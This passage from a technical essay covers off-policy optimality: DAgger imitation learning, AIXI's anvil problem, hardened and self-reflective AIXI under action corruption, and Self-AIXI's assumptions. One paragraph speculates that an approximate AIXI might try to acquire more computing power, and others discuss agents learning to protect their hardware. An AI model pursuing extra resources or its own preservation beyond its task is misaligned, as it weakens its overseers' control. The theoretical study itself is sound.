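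Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. It then runs that policy and records the situations the policy reaches, and the expert says what she would have done in each one. DAgger adds her answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. The expert thus gives advice about situations she would never have entered herself.

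The method's guarantee depends on $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations it encounters itself, its extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. With $u = 3$ and the earlier figures, the bound falls from 10 to 0.3. But if one mistake can ruin every later step, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

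Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from a human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from the learner's mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner's kart never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A character trained only on the program's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, because it had no examples of how to get free. DAgger produced such examples by letting the learner get stuck.

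These results favour off-policy optimality less clearly than they first seem to. The kart did reach the edge of the track, so someone who thinks only reached histories matter can agree that its behaviour there mattered. DAgger's guarantee also covers only situations that the learned policy encounters. Behaviour cloning failed because it trained on histories the expert reached, not those the learner reached. But nobody could have listed the learner's histories before running it, and a designer who can't run it safely may have to prepare it for many situations that never occur.

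Later work showed that the effect of task length depends on the kind of action. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) credit Foster and colleagues with showing in 2024 that, for discrete actions such as chess moves or words, a suitable training objective can sometimes remove the harmful effect of task length entirely. This objective, log-loss, penalises the learner by $-\log p$ when it gave probability $p$ to the expert's action. Over a demonstration, these penalties add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner would make all the expert's choices in those situations. Training therefore favours agreement over whole runs. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert in only 1 per cent of runs, its average reward is at most 0.01 below the expert's, whether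 a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

A robot's steering angles and motor forces vary continuously, so a learner cannot expect to match them exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in this setting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Their result covers systems in which disturbances die out quickly by themselves, if the learned policy is smooth and either deterministic or subject only to noise that doesn't depend on the situation. In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other. A learner that closely matches the demonstrations destabilises one of the two systems, where its small errors multiply.

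More complicated policies can avoid this result. In a simulation, policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better than behaviour cloning with one action at a time. If the expert's demonstrations are varied enough, even plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning (2025)* starts from the exponential result and studies changes to both how the policy acts and how the data are collected.

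### Can an agent be ready for everything?

Off-policy optimality is too much to require of every learner. With ten actions and ten percepts, there are already $10^{40}$ histories of 20 steps, so no one can test a policy on each of them. Even where a policy that is optimal after every history exists, a learner may have no way to find it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a continuous system may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid exponentially growing error. These difficulties are weaker objections to more modest demands, such as a limit on how badly the agent may behave after a departure.

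It is also unclear what "optimal" means after an event of probability zero. Blume and Meier define a player's expected payoff from a given point only if play reaches that point with positive probability. When a history has probability zero only because of the agent's own choice of action, we can solve the problem with trembles, which give the agent a positive probability of taking the other action by mistake. The beliefs about what comes next are the same whatever that probability is.

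Trembles in the agent's actions don't help when the impossible event is a percept. Take the earlier agent that was certain a door was locked, and suppose that the door opens. Either a burglar or a caretaker might have opened it, and the agent should run from one and greet the other. We could give the burglar a tiny probability $\eta$ and the caretaker the much smaller probability $\eta^2$. After the door opens, the probability of a burglar is then

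$$\frac{\eta}{\eta+\eta^2} = \frac{1}{1+\eta},$$

which approaches 1 as $\eta$ shrinks. If we exchange the two probabilities, the agent becomes nearly certain that it was the caretaker. Both versions start from beliefs that approach certainty that the door is locked, so the original beliefs can't settle which response is optimal. A designer can avoid the problem by giving every possible percept positive probability from the beginning, as AIXI's mixture does, but then she has to choose those probabilities, and the agent's response to surprises will depend on her choice.

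Critics also argue that preparing for impossible cases wastes effort. In the tree with 1 per cent errors, changing the second choice from down to up gains 0.00588 for an agent that chooses right, while changing the first choice from left to right gains about 0.398 for one that would choose up. Anyone with time to correct only one mistake should normally correct the first choice. Rare situations can also crowd out common ones in training. In the Mario experiment, one version of DAgger let the expert control some of the play in early rounds. Its character travelled 3,030 units per stage, slightly further than the 2,980 of a character trained without this help. Ross and colleagues suggest that the data for the character trained without help may have contained too many examples of being stuck in the same place.

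The objection is sound if the cases are impossible. If they are merely improbable, preparing for them is worthwhile when $T\delta$ times the reduction in $L$ outweighs the effort required. For a long-running agent that could do serious damage, this can justify a lot of work on a history nobody expects.

### Optimal or merely harmless

In most unexpected situations, people would be content if the agent did no damage, even if it did nothing useful. This is a different requirement from optimality, which concerns only reward. Let $D^\pi_\nu(h)$ be the expected harm from a history $h$ onward, measured in injuries or whatever else the safety claim covers. The agent's behaviour after $h$ is harmless to within $c$ if $D^\pi_\nu(h) \leq c$.

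Mario stuck against an obstacle is far from optimal, but the real-world equivalent might be a robot standing still in a corridor. The equivalent of the kart's fall is a vehicle leaving the road. A measure of reward alone might give these two failures the same score. Optimal behaviour can also be harmful if the reward doesn't account for the harm. Suppose going up earned 0.6 by taking the quickest route through a crowd, and collisions didn't reduce the reward. Going up would then be both optimal and dangerous.

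A claim that an agent is safe requires only that its behaviour be harmless. If behaviour is harmless to within $c$ at every point where a run might leave the expected histories, departures add at most $T\delta c$ to the expected harm. This bound doesn't depend on the best achievable reward $V^*_\nu$, so the person making the claim only has to show that the chosen actions keep harm below $c$, without comparing every available action. If $c$ is small enough, she doesn't need a precise estimate of $\delta$ either. The stronger claim that the agent will keep performing well after a surprise requires behaviour close to optimal.

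Harmless behaviour can be much easier to achieve than accurate imitation. In Simchowitz and colleagues' proof, a policy that did nothing would have kept both possible systems steady, although it would have imitated neither expert. In their simulation, doing nothing produced larger errors than the learned policies at first, but only the learned policies' errors grew, and by the end they all did worse than doing nothing.

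Doing nothing worked because the systems settled down by themselves. A delivery robot that meets something unexpected can usually stop and wait for help, but an aircraft in flight can't. After a surprise, its autopilot can avoid harm only by continuing to fly well enough to land.

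## When the action carried out is not the one chosen

An agent can respond well each time the action carried out differs from the one it chose, and still do badly overall if it never learns to expect the next such fault. AIXI's definition doesn't specify what it does after a fault. The most natural way to complete the definition makes AIXI off-policy optimal by its own beliefs, but prevents it from learning that something interferes with its actions.

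### The anvil problem

In *Anvil Problem*, Fox traces this dispute to a blog comment of 15 March 2008. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, predicted that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head just to see what happened. His reason was that AIXI cannot conceive of an outside event changing its own computations.

The prediction depends on AIXI treating itself as separate from the world. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, meaning that it assumes nothing that happens in the environment can affect its policy. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating her. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their environment, describes the same separation in traditional models of rational action generally.

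AIXI might still avoid destroying itself. It can learn that anvils smash machines, including one that looks like its own hardware. The environments it considers are programs that may stop producing percepts, and by the usual convention the missing rewards count as zero from then on, so AIXI may also have a reason to avoid anything that would end its percepts. But it cannot represent that its choices come from a machine the anvil could break.

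Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo whom Hutter advises, argued with him about this for some time. Hutter insisted that AIXI would leave the anvil alone, because people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. Wyeth replied that when a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain with electrodes, the patient can notice that her behaviour changes and infer that her thinking is physical. He asked whether AIXI could make the same discovery. Eventually they found that they had been assuming different definitions of what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

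If an electrode changes one of AIXI's actions, AIXI ends up on a history that its own choices could not have produced. The requirement to maximise value from the start allows it to do anything on such a history, so we can't say how AIXI would respond to this kind of brain surgery without adding something to its definition.

### Two ways to complete the definition

The simpler addition is the one in Leike and Hutter's definition, which applies AIXI's planning formula after every history. Call the result direct AIXI. After a history $h_{<t}$, it takes the recorded actions as given, updates its beliefs on the percepts that followed them, and picks

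$$a_t \in \arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(h_{<t},a).$$

Wyeth compares this to a person who takes over a video game from a friend who has been playing badly. She has watched both the buttons he pressed and the screen. She learns about the game from his moves, but she learns nothing about its rules from the fact that the moves were bad. Direct AIXI treats an action caused by an electrode in the same way.

The other addition ignores the recorded actions. It starts from a deterministic AIXI policy $\pi$, which breaks ties between equally good actions in some fixed way, and works out from the percepts alone what that policy would have chosen:

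$$\hat a_1 = \pi(\epsilon), \qquad \hat a_2 = \pi(\hat a_1e_1), \qquad \hat a_k = \pi(\hat a_1e_1\ldots\hat a_{k-1}e_{k-1}).$$

The agent then acts as $\pi$ would after the reconstructed history $\hat a_1e_1\ldots\hat a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) credits this version to himself and Hutter and calls it "hardened AIXI", by analogy with electronics hardened against radiation.

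Suppose AIXI chooses the right-hand tunnel, a fault sends it into the left-hand one, and its camera shows where it is.

| | Direct AIXI | Hardened AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Action chosen | right | right |
| Action carried out | left | left |
| Percept | view of the left tunnel | view of the left tunnel |
| History it reasons from | left, then view of the left tunnel | right, then view of the left tunnel |
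| What it can learn | going left leads to the left tunnel | choosing right can lead to the left tunnel |

Without faults the reconstructed history matches the real one, and the two versions behave identically.

Hardened AIXI loses information by ignoring the recorded actions. If the tunnels are dark and look alike, direct AIXI knows from its record that it is in the left one, while hardened AIXI has no direct sign that anything went wrong. Wyeth's remedy is to include an image of each executed action in the percept, as if the agent could see itself in a mirror. Hardened AIXI can then compare the action it chose with the one carried out. The image does not help direct AIXI in the same way, because its record already contains the executed action and so always matches the image.

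Wyeth suspects that human memory works more like the hardened version. People remember percepts, such as seeing their hands move and hearing their own words, and may reconstruct the decisions behind those actions afterwards. He admits this argument is far from rigorous.

### The corruption theorem

At time $t$, the policy chooses action $a_t$, and the action carried out is $b_t$. A corruption function $f(b_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ gives the probability that $b_t$ is carried out when the agent chooses $a_t$ after history $h_{<t}$. The history contains the earlier chosen actions and the percepts, so the interference can depend on where the agent is and what it has already tried. If nothing interferes, $f$ gives probability 1 to $b_t = a_t$.

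We can treat the interference as part of the agent or as part of the world. If we treat it as part of the agent, the result is the corrupted policy

$$(f\circ\pi)(b_t \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t}\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})\,f(b_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

Suppose a policy chooses to lift an object with probability 0.8 and to drop it with probability 0.2. If half of all lifts turn into drops and drops never change, the corrupted policy drops the object with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6.

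If we treat the interference as part of the world, the true environment $\mu$ becomes an extended environment $\mu_f$, which receives the chosen actions, corrupts them and then responds as $\mu$ would:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{b_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, b_{1:t})\prod_{k=1}^{t}f(b_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

In the video game, a friend in another room sometimes hacks into the console and changes the player's button presses, so the action carried out is not the one the player chose. To the player, this interference is just another part of how the game works.

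Let $\hat\pi$ be the hardened version of $\pi$. Wyeth's theorem implies that

$$V^{f\circ\hat\pi}_\mu(\epsilon) = V^{\pi}_{\mu_f}(\epsilon).$$

Hardened AIXI with corrupted actions earns as much in the true environment as ordinary AIXI with uncorrupted actions earns in the extended environment.

Hardened AIXI recomputes its choices from its percepts, so after any percept sequence it makes the same choices that ordinary AIXI would make in $\mu_f$. Given those choices, the probability of that percept sequence in $\mu$ under corruption is a sum over every action sequence that might have been carried out, and $\mu_f$ is defined as that sum. Both agents therefore receive every percept sequence, including its rewards, with the same probability. This proof fails for direct AIXI because the executed actions enter its history and can change what it chooses next.

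If $\mu$ and $f$ are both computable, $\mu_f$ is among the environments that AIXI considers from the beginning. Hardened AIXI can therefore learn about interference with its actions the same way AIXI learns about anything else.

### A robot in a radioactive room

Some dangers from an agent's own hardware need no such repair. Soares, a critic of AIXI, gives an example in which an agent can take one prize from a box or do a very long calculation to open the box and get all ten. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Wyeth thinks a program that approximates AIXI could learn from some experience to avoid losing the prizes, because it can predict what the box does when the hardware heats up. Heat that disturbs the program's own decisions is a harder problem, because AIXI plans its decisions rather than predicting them.

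Samuel Alexander suggested a simpler case to Wyeth, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware. Suppose each hour the robot can either sweep a corridor, for a reward of 0.6, or enter a radioactive room. In the room, it can lift a drum of waste into a container, for a reward of 1, or drop it, for a reward of 0. The radiation turns half of its lifts into drops.

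For simplicity, the robot looks only one hour ahead. It starts with two hypotheses about what happens when it chooses to lift. Under the mild one, which has weight 0.9, the drum falls 5 per cent of the time. Under the severe one, which has weight 0.1 and is true, it falls half the time. Going in is worth 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, so either version of AIXI would enter.

After a spill, hardened AIXI reconstructs its choice and finds that it tried to lift the drum and failed. A failed lift is ten times as likely under the severe hypothesis as under the mild one, while a successful lift is 1.9 times as likely under the mild hypothesis. Direct AIXI's history records the same spill as a decision to drop the drum. The drum would fall after that decision under either hypothesis, so the spill doesn't change direct AIXI's beliefs. But every action recorded as a lift succeeds, so it grows more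 confident in the mild hypothesis.

| Visit | Result | Direct: weight on mild | Direct: value of going in | Hardened: weight on mild | Hardened: value of going in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the first | | 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.90 | 0.905 |
| 1 | spill | 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.47 | 0.713 |
| 2 | drum lifted | 0.94 | 0.925 | 0.63 | 0.784 |
| 3 | spill | 0.94 | 0.925 | 0.15 | 0.566 |

After the third visit, hardened AIXI values the room less than the corridor and stays out. With a longer horizon, it might go in a few more times for the information. Direct AIXI returns every hour, however many spills it has seen, because each time it expects to lift the drum as planned. It earns 0.5 an hour on average, less than the corridor's 0.6.

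Direct AIXI is off-policy optimal by its own beliefs. Its mistake comes from using $Q^*$, which is calculated as if the agent will carry out the best continuation. Hardened AIXI can violate off-policy optimality because it may ignore what its record shows, but it earns more reward in this example.

### From small faults to the anvil

An agent cannot learn about falling anvils after one has destroyed it, so hardened AIXI would have to generalise from milder interference. Wyeth proposes that engineers first show the agent plenty of data about the outside world and tamper harmlessly with its hardware, and only then give it powerful actuators. Because the tampering changes the agent's actions in accordance with the laws of physics, the agent should, as it learns physics, give more weight to environments in which physical damage to that hardware prevents its choices from taking effect. In these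 environments, an anvil might permanently end its control. If the agent values its future at 0.8 and sees a 10 per cent chance that the anvil will reduce this to zero, experimenting with the anvil reduces that value by an average of 0.08, before any benefit from what the agent learns.

The agent might also overgeneralise from the tampering and conclude that its choices never matter, since physics governs its hardware at all times. Wyeth expects the evidence to favour the opposite conclusion whenever the hardware works properly, because the agent can recompute its choices exactly, while predicting them from the physics of a machine that runs AIXI would be very difficult. For example, if the physical hypothesis gives each action that occurs a probability of 0.9, and the hypothesis that choices take effect gives it a probability of 1, then after 100 actions the evidence favours the second by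 about 38,000 to 1. During tampering, the recomputed choices stop matching the actions, and the physical hypothesis predicts the actions better.

The theorem does not establish this reassuring story about anvils. The equation holds for every deterministic policy, including a foolish one, so it shows only that hardened AIXI handles corruption exactly as well as AIXI handles $\mu_f$. Wyeth interprets this as dealing with computable corruption optimally, but AIXI is optimal only on average over its mixture. In a particular environment, it may bring about an irreversible disaster before it has learned to expect one. The claim that the agent will generalise from harmless tampering to destruction rests on a plausible guess about which environments have short programs.

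Wyeth says he hopes to stand by the main claims of his papers in ten years, but that discussion often changes his mind about what he writes in forum posts. The argument about anvils relies much more on intuition than the theorem, which readers can check for themselves.

The theorem also requires the agent to recompute its past choices exactly. The agent must remember its percepts correctly, and the interference must not alter the recomputation. At step 1,000, it has to recompute 999 earlier choices before making the next one.

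A physical machine could at best approximate AIXI, and this creates a problem that exact AIXI doesn't have. Suppose the machine had a second to choose each action last year and now has a minute. When it recomputes last year's choices, it may find better ones and may classify its old actions as corrupted. It could then conclude that more computing power reduces corruption and try to acquire more. Wyeth considers this possible under some approximation schemes but has not been able to prove it, because the approximations may converge erratically.

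### Objections

Wyeth's readers responded to Hutter's remark about souls by pointing out that people also feel pain. A child who believes in an immaterial soul still avoids hot stoves because they hurt. One reader added that people who cannot feel pain do seriously injure themselves, sometimes losing their sight or their legs, so dualism may be harmless only because pain makes up for it.

Wyeth replied that engineers can give AIXI an equivalent by lowering its reward when its body is at risk. Another reader doubted that anyone could explain to AIXI what "its body" is, since it starts with no knowledge of our universe. Wyeth answered that nobody needs to, because sensors can send pain signals from the start and AIXI can learn to avoid them long before it knows what they mean. He thinks this kind of reward is wise, but hopes that a sufficiently capable agent could learn from the tampering alone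 to protect itself.

Pain signals also have a weakness, which came up in an older debate about AIXI. An agent that has received only small, brief punishments for going near a cliff may still expect a large reward at the bottom. Experiencing only harmless tampering leaves the same doubt. In both cases the agent must extrapolate from minor damage to total destruction, and it would not survive testing whether the extrapolation is correct.

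A further objection is that an agent containing an approximate model of itself cannot work out in detail what a machine ten times as capable would do, let alone what that machine's successors would do. It can predict what will happen if it loses computing power, because the weaker machine is simpler than itself. Wyeth agreed that gains in intelligence may be harder to understand than losses, and called it an open question whether hardened AIXI could pursue additional computing power sensibly.

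*The Problem with AIXI* objects more fundamentally that AIXI's method of prediction is Cartesian, which would make it a poor foundation for artificial intelligence even if a computer could carry it out. Hardened AIXI is still Cartesian. It can learn that its choices sometimes fail to take effect, and physics can help it predict when, but it cannot believe that its choices depend on its hardware. Wyeth concedes this but doubts that it matters much in practice. He also concedes that seeing that computers exist may not be enough for the agent to consider that it is part of the universe. It learns about its own position only from interference that affects its performance.

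### An agent that predicts its own actions

Hardened AIXI recomputes its past choices. An agent could instead predict its actions in the same way as percepts. Wyeth and Hutter studied the simplest version, joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. AIXI-like choices are harder to compute than any component of that distribution, so joint AIXI is not guaranteed to learn to predict them.

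The difficulty can also affect percepts. In an environment where each percept copies the preceding action, some sequences of actions prevent joint AIXI from ever learning this rule. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn deterministic environments, whatever the actions. An adversary might select the harmful sequences, but Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself.

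In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth avoids the difficulty with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. With this device, an agent can include its own policy among the things it predicts. His self-reflective AIXI picks

$$a_t \in \arg\max_a Q_\xi(h_{<t},a),$$

where $\xi$ now predicts the agent's later actions as well as its percepts. The agent optimises only its present action and makes no assumption that it will choose well afterwards.

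This agent handles the radioactive room without reconstructing anything. Its record shows that it has entered three times and dropped the drum twice, so it predicts that it may well drop the next one. If it starts with the same two hypotheses, applied to how often it drops drums in that room, its calculations match those of hardened AIXI in the table, and it also goes to the corridor after the third visit.

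Wyeth argues that the agent's predictions become accurate along its own path if the environment, the policy and the corruption function are all computable with the oracle's help. If the corruption also gives every action at least some fixed positive probability, the agent's action-values approach the true values, which account for future corruption. In the limit, the agent therefore chooses a nearly optimal action given that corruption. This additional condition is strong because it requires corruption to keep giving the agent experience of every action.

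An agent whose predictions are accurate may still not know whether the action it chooses now will take effect. Wyeth describes two cases in which this does no harm. If the agent has no control, $f$ ignores its choice, so every choice is equally good. If the only interference is noise that occasionally replaces the choice with another action at random, the agent still does best to choose the action it wants.

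Crossed wires, where a fault always swaps two actions, are a different case. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 1 and lever B gives 0. Self-reflective AIXI knows what each lever gives, so it chooses A, but the fault pulls B and it gets 0. It then sees that it pulled B and got nothing, so it chooses A again. Hardened AIXI learns that choosing B gives a reward of 1, and gets the full reward from then on. Wyeth considers self-reflective AIXI's choice reasonable, because a decision theory should identify which action the agent wants if it has control. That may be a fair standard for a theory, but an engineer whose robot has crossed wires would prefer hardened AIXI.

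Self-reflective AIXI also does not assume that it will follow its own plans, so it may reject a good plan because it predicts that it might not carry the plan out. Wyeth suspects that this trade-off is unavoidable, since an agent that assumed it would follow its plans could not reason about corruption of its later actions. Hardened AIXI makes that assumption and still reasons about corruption, by treating the corruption as part of the environment, but this works only if it can recompute its past choices exactly.

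## When an agent predicts its own later behaviour

An agent that doesn't assume it will follow its own plans can reject a plan that it would have carried out successfully. Wyeth gives an example called "sink or swim", which he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent wants to get from one island to another, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. It swims well enough to cross easily, but once it is in the water, it could also choose to sink.

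### Sink or swim

Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. AIXI assumes that it will make the best choice in the water, so it values jumping in at 1 and jumps. An agent that predicts its own choice, and expects to sink with probability $p$, values jumping at $1-p$, so it stays if $p$ is above 0.5.

The longer the swim, the more the agent must trust its own later choices. Suppose the swim takes ten strokes, and the agent thinks it will choose to swim each stroke with probability $q$ and otherwise sink. It then expects to arrive with probability $q^{10}$, which exceeds one half only if $q$ is above about 93 per cent. For a hundred strokes, $q$ must be above about 99.3 per cent. A small doubt about each action can therefore rule out any plan with enough steps.

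Whether staying is a mistake depends on what the agent would actually do in the water. The table shows the results for agents that are certain what they would do there, whether or not they are right.

| The agent expects | It would really swim | It would really sink |
|---|---|---|
| to swim | jumps and gets 1 | jumps and gets 0 |
| to sink | stays and gets 0.5 | stays and gets 0.5 |

An agent that expects to sink, and would, is right to stay. Its only fault is that it would choose badly in the water, which it never enters. If an agent expects to sink but would actually swim, its behaviour in the water would be optimal, and it loses 0.5 only because of its false belief about itself. The agent that jumps and drowns overestimates how well it will act later, like direct AIXI in the radioactive room.

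Self-reflective AIXI picks the action with the highest predicted value at each step. In the water, sinking is worth 0, and swimming is worth more than 0 as long as the agent gives some probability to completing the later strokes. It would therefore swim every stroke, and its doubts about completing them would be unfounded.

If the agent can also turn back, its doubt that it will get across can be self-fulfilling. Suppose turning back is worth 0.4, and the agent expects to swim each later stroke with probability 0.9 and otherwise sink. Swimming the first stroke leaves nine more, so it is worth $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. This is less than 0.4, so the agent turns back and doesn't get across.

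Similar doubts can stop AIXI from exploring if it believes its environment may contain a trap it cannot escape. Wyeth finds the swimmer's case more jarring, because a designer could have made the agent trust itself by having it plan ahead as AIXI does.

### One-step gains on the optimal path

The earlier loss identity measures each action by $Q^*$, but an agent that predicts its own behaviour measures actions by $Q^\pi$, where $\pi$ is its own policy. Exchanging the two policies in the performance difference lemma gives an identity in these terms:

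$$V^*_\nu(\epsilon) - V^\pi_\nu(\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_\nu\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big(Q^\pi_\nu(h_{<t},a_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, and the expectation is over the histories that $\pi^*$ produces. Each term in the sum is a one-step gain, the amount the agent's value would rise if it took the optimal policy's action once and then returned to its own policy. These gains can be negative, unlike the losses in the earlier identity.

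The table applies the identity, without discounting, to two agents that stay on the first island. The optimal policy jumps and then swims.

| Policy | Gain from jumping | Gain from swimming | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays, would sink | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| stays, would swim | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 |

The agent that would swim could gain 0.5 by changing its first choice, but it misses this gain because it predicts its own later behaviour wrongly. The agent that would sink would gain nothing by changing its first choice alone, and could gain from a different later choice only if it were already in the water, where it never goes.

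A policy is locally optimal after a history if it takes only actions with the highest $Q^\pi$ there. The agent that would sink is locally optimal on every history it reaches, yet it gets only half of what it could. So an agent's policy is guaranteed to be optimal if it chooses the actions with the highest $Q^*$ on its own path, but not if it is only locally optimal there.

An agent that is locally optimal after every history is optimal, because no one-step gain is positive and so the shortfall is zero. More generally, if no one-step gain exceeds $\delta$, the shortfall is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.9$.

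This is consistent with the earlier result that changing a fixed policy on unreached histories leaves its value the same, because a self-predicting agent's first choice depends on what it expects to do later. If it became a reliable swimmer and knew it, it would also jump.

Suppose that in the ten-stroke version the agent would sink at every stroke. Changing a single choice then helps only at the tenth stroke, because swimming an earlier stroke gains nothing if the agent sinks at the next one. Once the agent would swim the tenth stroke, swimming the ninth becomes worthwhile, and so on back to the shore, until jumping is worthwhile too. An agent that improves one choice at a time can therefore learn to cross, but it has to start with the stroke furthest from anything it has experienced.

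### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that improves its behaviour one action at a time. It was designed to avoid the waste in AIXI's planning, which starts again after every new observation. Systems such as the game-playing program MuZero save some of this work by learning to predict the actions their own search recommends. Self-AIXI relies on learned predictions for everything after its next action.

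Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture environment $\xi$ and adds a mixture policy $\zeta$, which predicts its own actions:

$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi \in \mathcal{P}} \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the class of policies that the agent might be following, and $\omega(\pi \mid h)$ is the weight it gives to each. Whenever the agent acts, the policies that predicted the action well gain weight. The agent then picks

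$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a),$$

where $Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$ is the weighted average of the action-values of all these policies in all the environments it considers possible.

Because the agent picks the best action by its own estimates, it tends to choose better than $\zeta$ predicts. It then learns from its own actions to expect better behaviour from itself, so its estimates of later values rise. Catt and colleagues describe this as an agent predicting its own small improvements.

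Their main theorem states that for every environment $\mu$ in the agent's class,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\mu\big[V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t})\big] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Self-AIXI's value therefore approaches AIXI's on the histories that Self-AIXI produces, when both values are calculated using the beliefs $\xi$. Another theorem compares their values in the true environment, but it also assumes that $\xi$ comes to give accurate predictions of what would happen if AIXI took over. In experiments, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI did better than one of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

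The main theorem assumes that $\mathcal{P}$ contains Self-AIXI's own policy. This is hard to arrange, because that policy depends on the weights given to the policies in $\mathcal{P}$. Wyeth notes that the paper gives no example of such a class, but that a reflective oracle can supply one. He objects more strongly to the theorem's other assumption, which concerns actions the agent does not take.

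### The off-policy condition

Let $\Delta(h) = V^*_\xi(h) - V^\zeta_\xi(h)$ be the gap, after history $h$, between the best achievable value and the value the agent predicts for itself. This gap has two sources. The first is that the agent may expect to take an action that is not the best by its own estimates, and this part shrinks as the agent learns to predict itself. The rest is at most $\gamma$ times the expected gap at the next step, after whichever action makes that gap largest. The agent may never take this action, so experience may never reduce the gap that follows it.

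Catt and colleagues therefore assume that from some time on,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big] \leq (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(ha_te_t)\big], \qquad 1+\alpha < \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

The expectations are over the histories that the agent's policy produces in $\xi$, and $a_t$ is the action the agent takes. So on average, the gap after the worst next action can exceed the gap after the agent's own next action only by a factor smaller than $1/\gamma$, which is about 1.11 when $\gamma = 0.9$. A policy that satisfies this condition is called "sensible off-policy". For such a policy, if the part of the gap that comes from the next action is below $\beta$, the whole gap is below $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$, so it goes to zero as $\beta$ does. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic classes of environments.

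Wyeth calls the condition inscrutable and says that it "essentially assumes the conclusion". He argues that in sink or swim, it amounts to knowing that you would swim if you jumped in, though you have never jumped.

A never-ending version of the example supports his objection. The agent gets a reward of 0.5 for each day it stays on the first island and 0 on the day it jumps in. The next day it can either swim, which gives 1 that day and every day after, or sink, which gives 0 from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, jumping at once and then swimming is worth 0.9.

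Suppose Self-AIXI knows all this and considers two policies for itself. Both stay on the island every day, but one would swim in the water and the other would sink. If their weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the agent values jumping at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is less than the 0.5 it gets by staying, so it stays. Both policies do the same, so seeing itself stay doesn't change the weights, and the agent never jumps. If it were in the water, it would swim, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking 0. Its true policy is therefore the one with weight 0.4, which satisfies the theorem's first assumption. Even so, its value remains at 0.5 when it could be 0.9.

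The off-policy condition fails in this example. The gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on the island and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 in the water, which is 1.5 times as large. Other numbers wouldn't help. If jumping is optimal but the agent thinks staying is at least as good, then

$$\Delta(\text{island}) = Q^*_\xi(\text{jump}) - Q^\zeta_\xi(\text{stay}) \leq Q^*_\xi(\text{jump}) - Q^\zeta_\xi(\text{jump}) = \gamma\,\Delta(\text{water}).$$

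The gap in the water is then at least $1/\gamma$ times the gap on the island, which violates the condition. So in this example, assuming the condition means assuming that the agent does not wrongly stay.

The argument works only if $\Delta$ uses the agent's predictions about itself. Catt and colleagues state their lemma for a general policy $\pi$ with value $V^\pi$, but they apply it to the predicted value $V^\zeta$ in their proof for Self-AIXI. If $\Delta$ used the agent's real behaviour, the gap in the water would be zero, because an agent in the water would swim. The condition would hold even though the agent would stay on the island forever.

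### Trusting oneself

Wyeth proposed a more transparent assumption for self-reflective AIXI, whose mixture $\xi$ predicts both actions and percepts. Let $\pi_S$ now be this agent's policy, and suppose the true environment $\mu$ is deterministic. His self-trust theorem claims that for every margin $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that if

$$\xi \geq (1-\delta)\,\mu^{\pi_S},$$

then $\pi_S$ is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in $\mu$. The inequality holds if the agent gives probability at least $1-\delta$ to the hypothesis that its environment is $\mu$ and its own policy is $\pi_S$.

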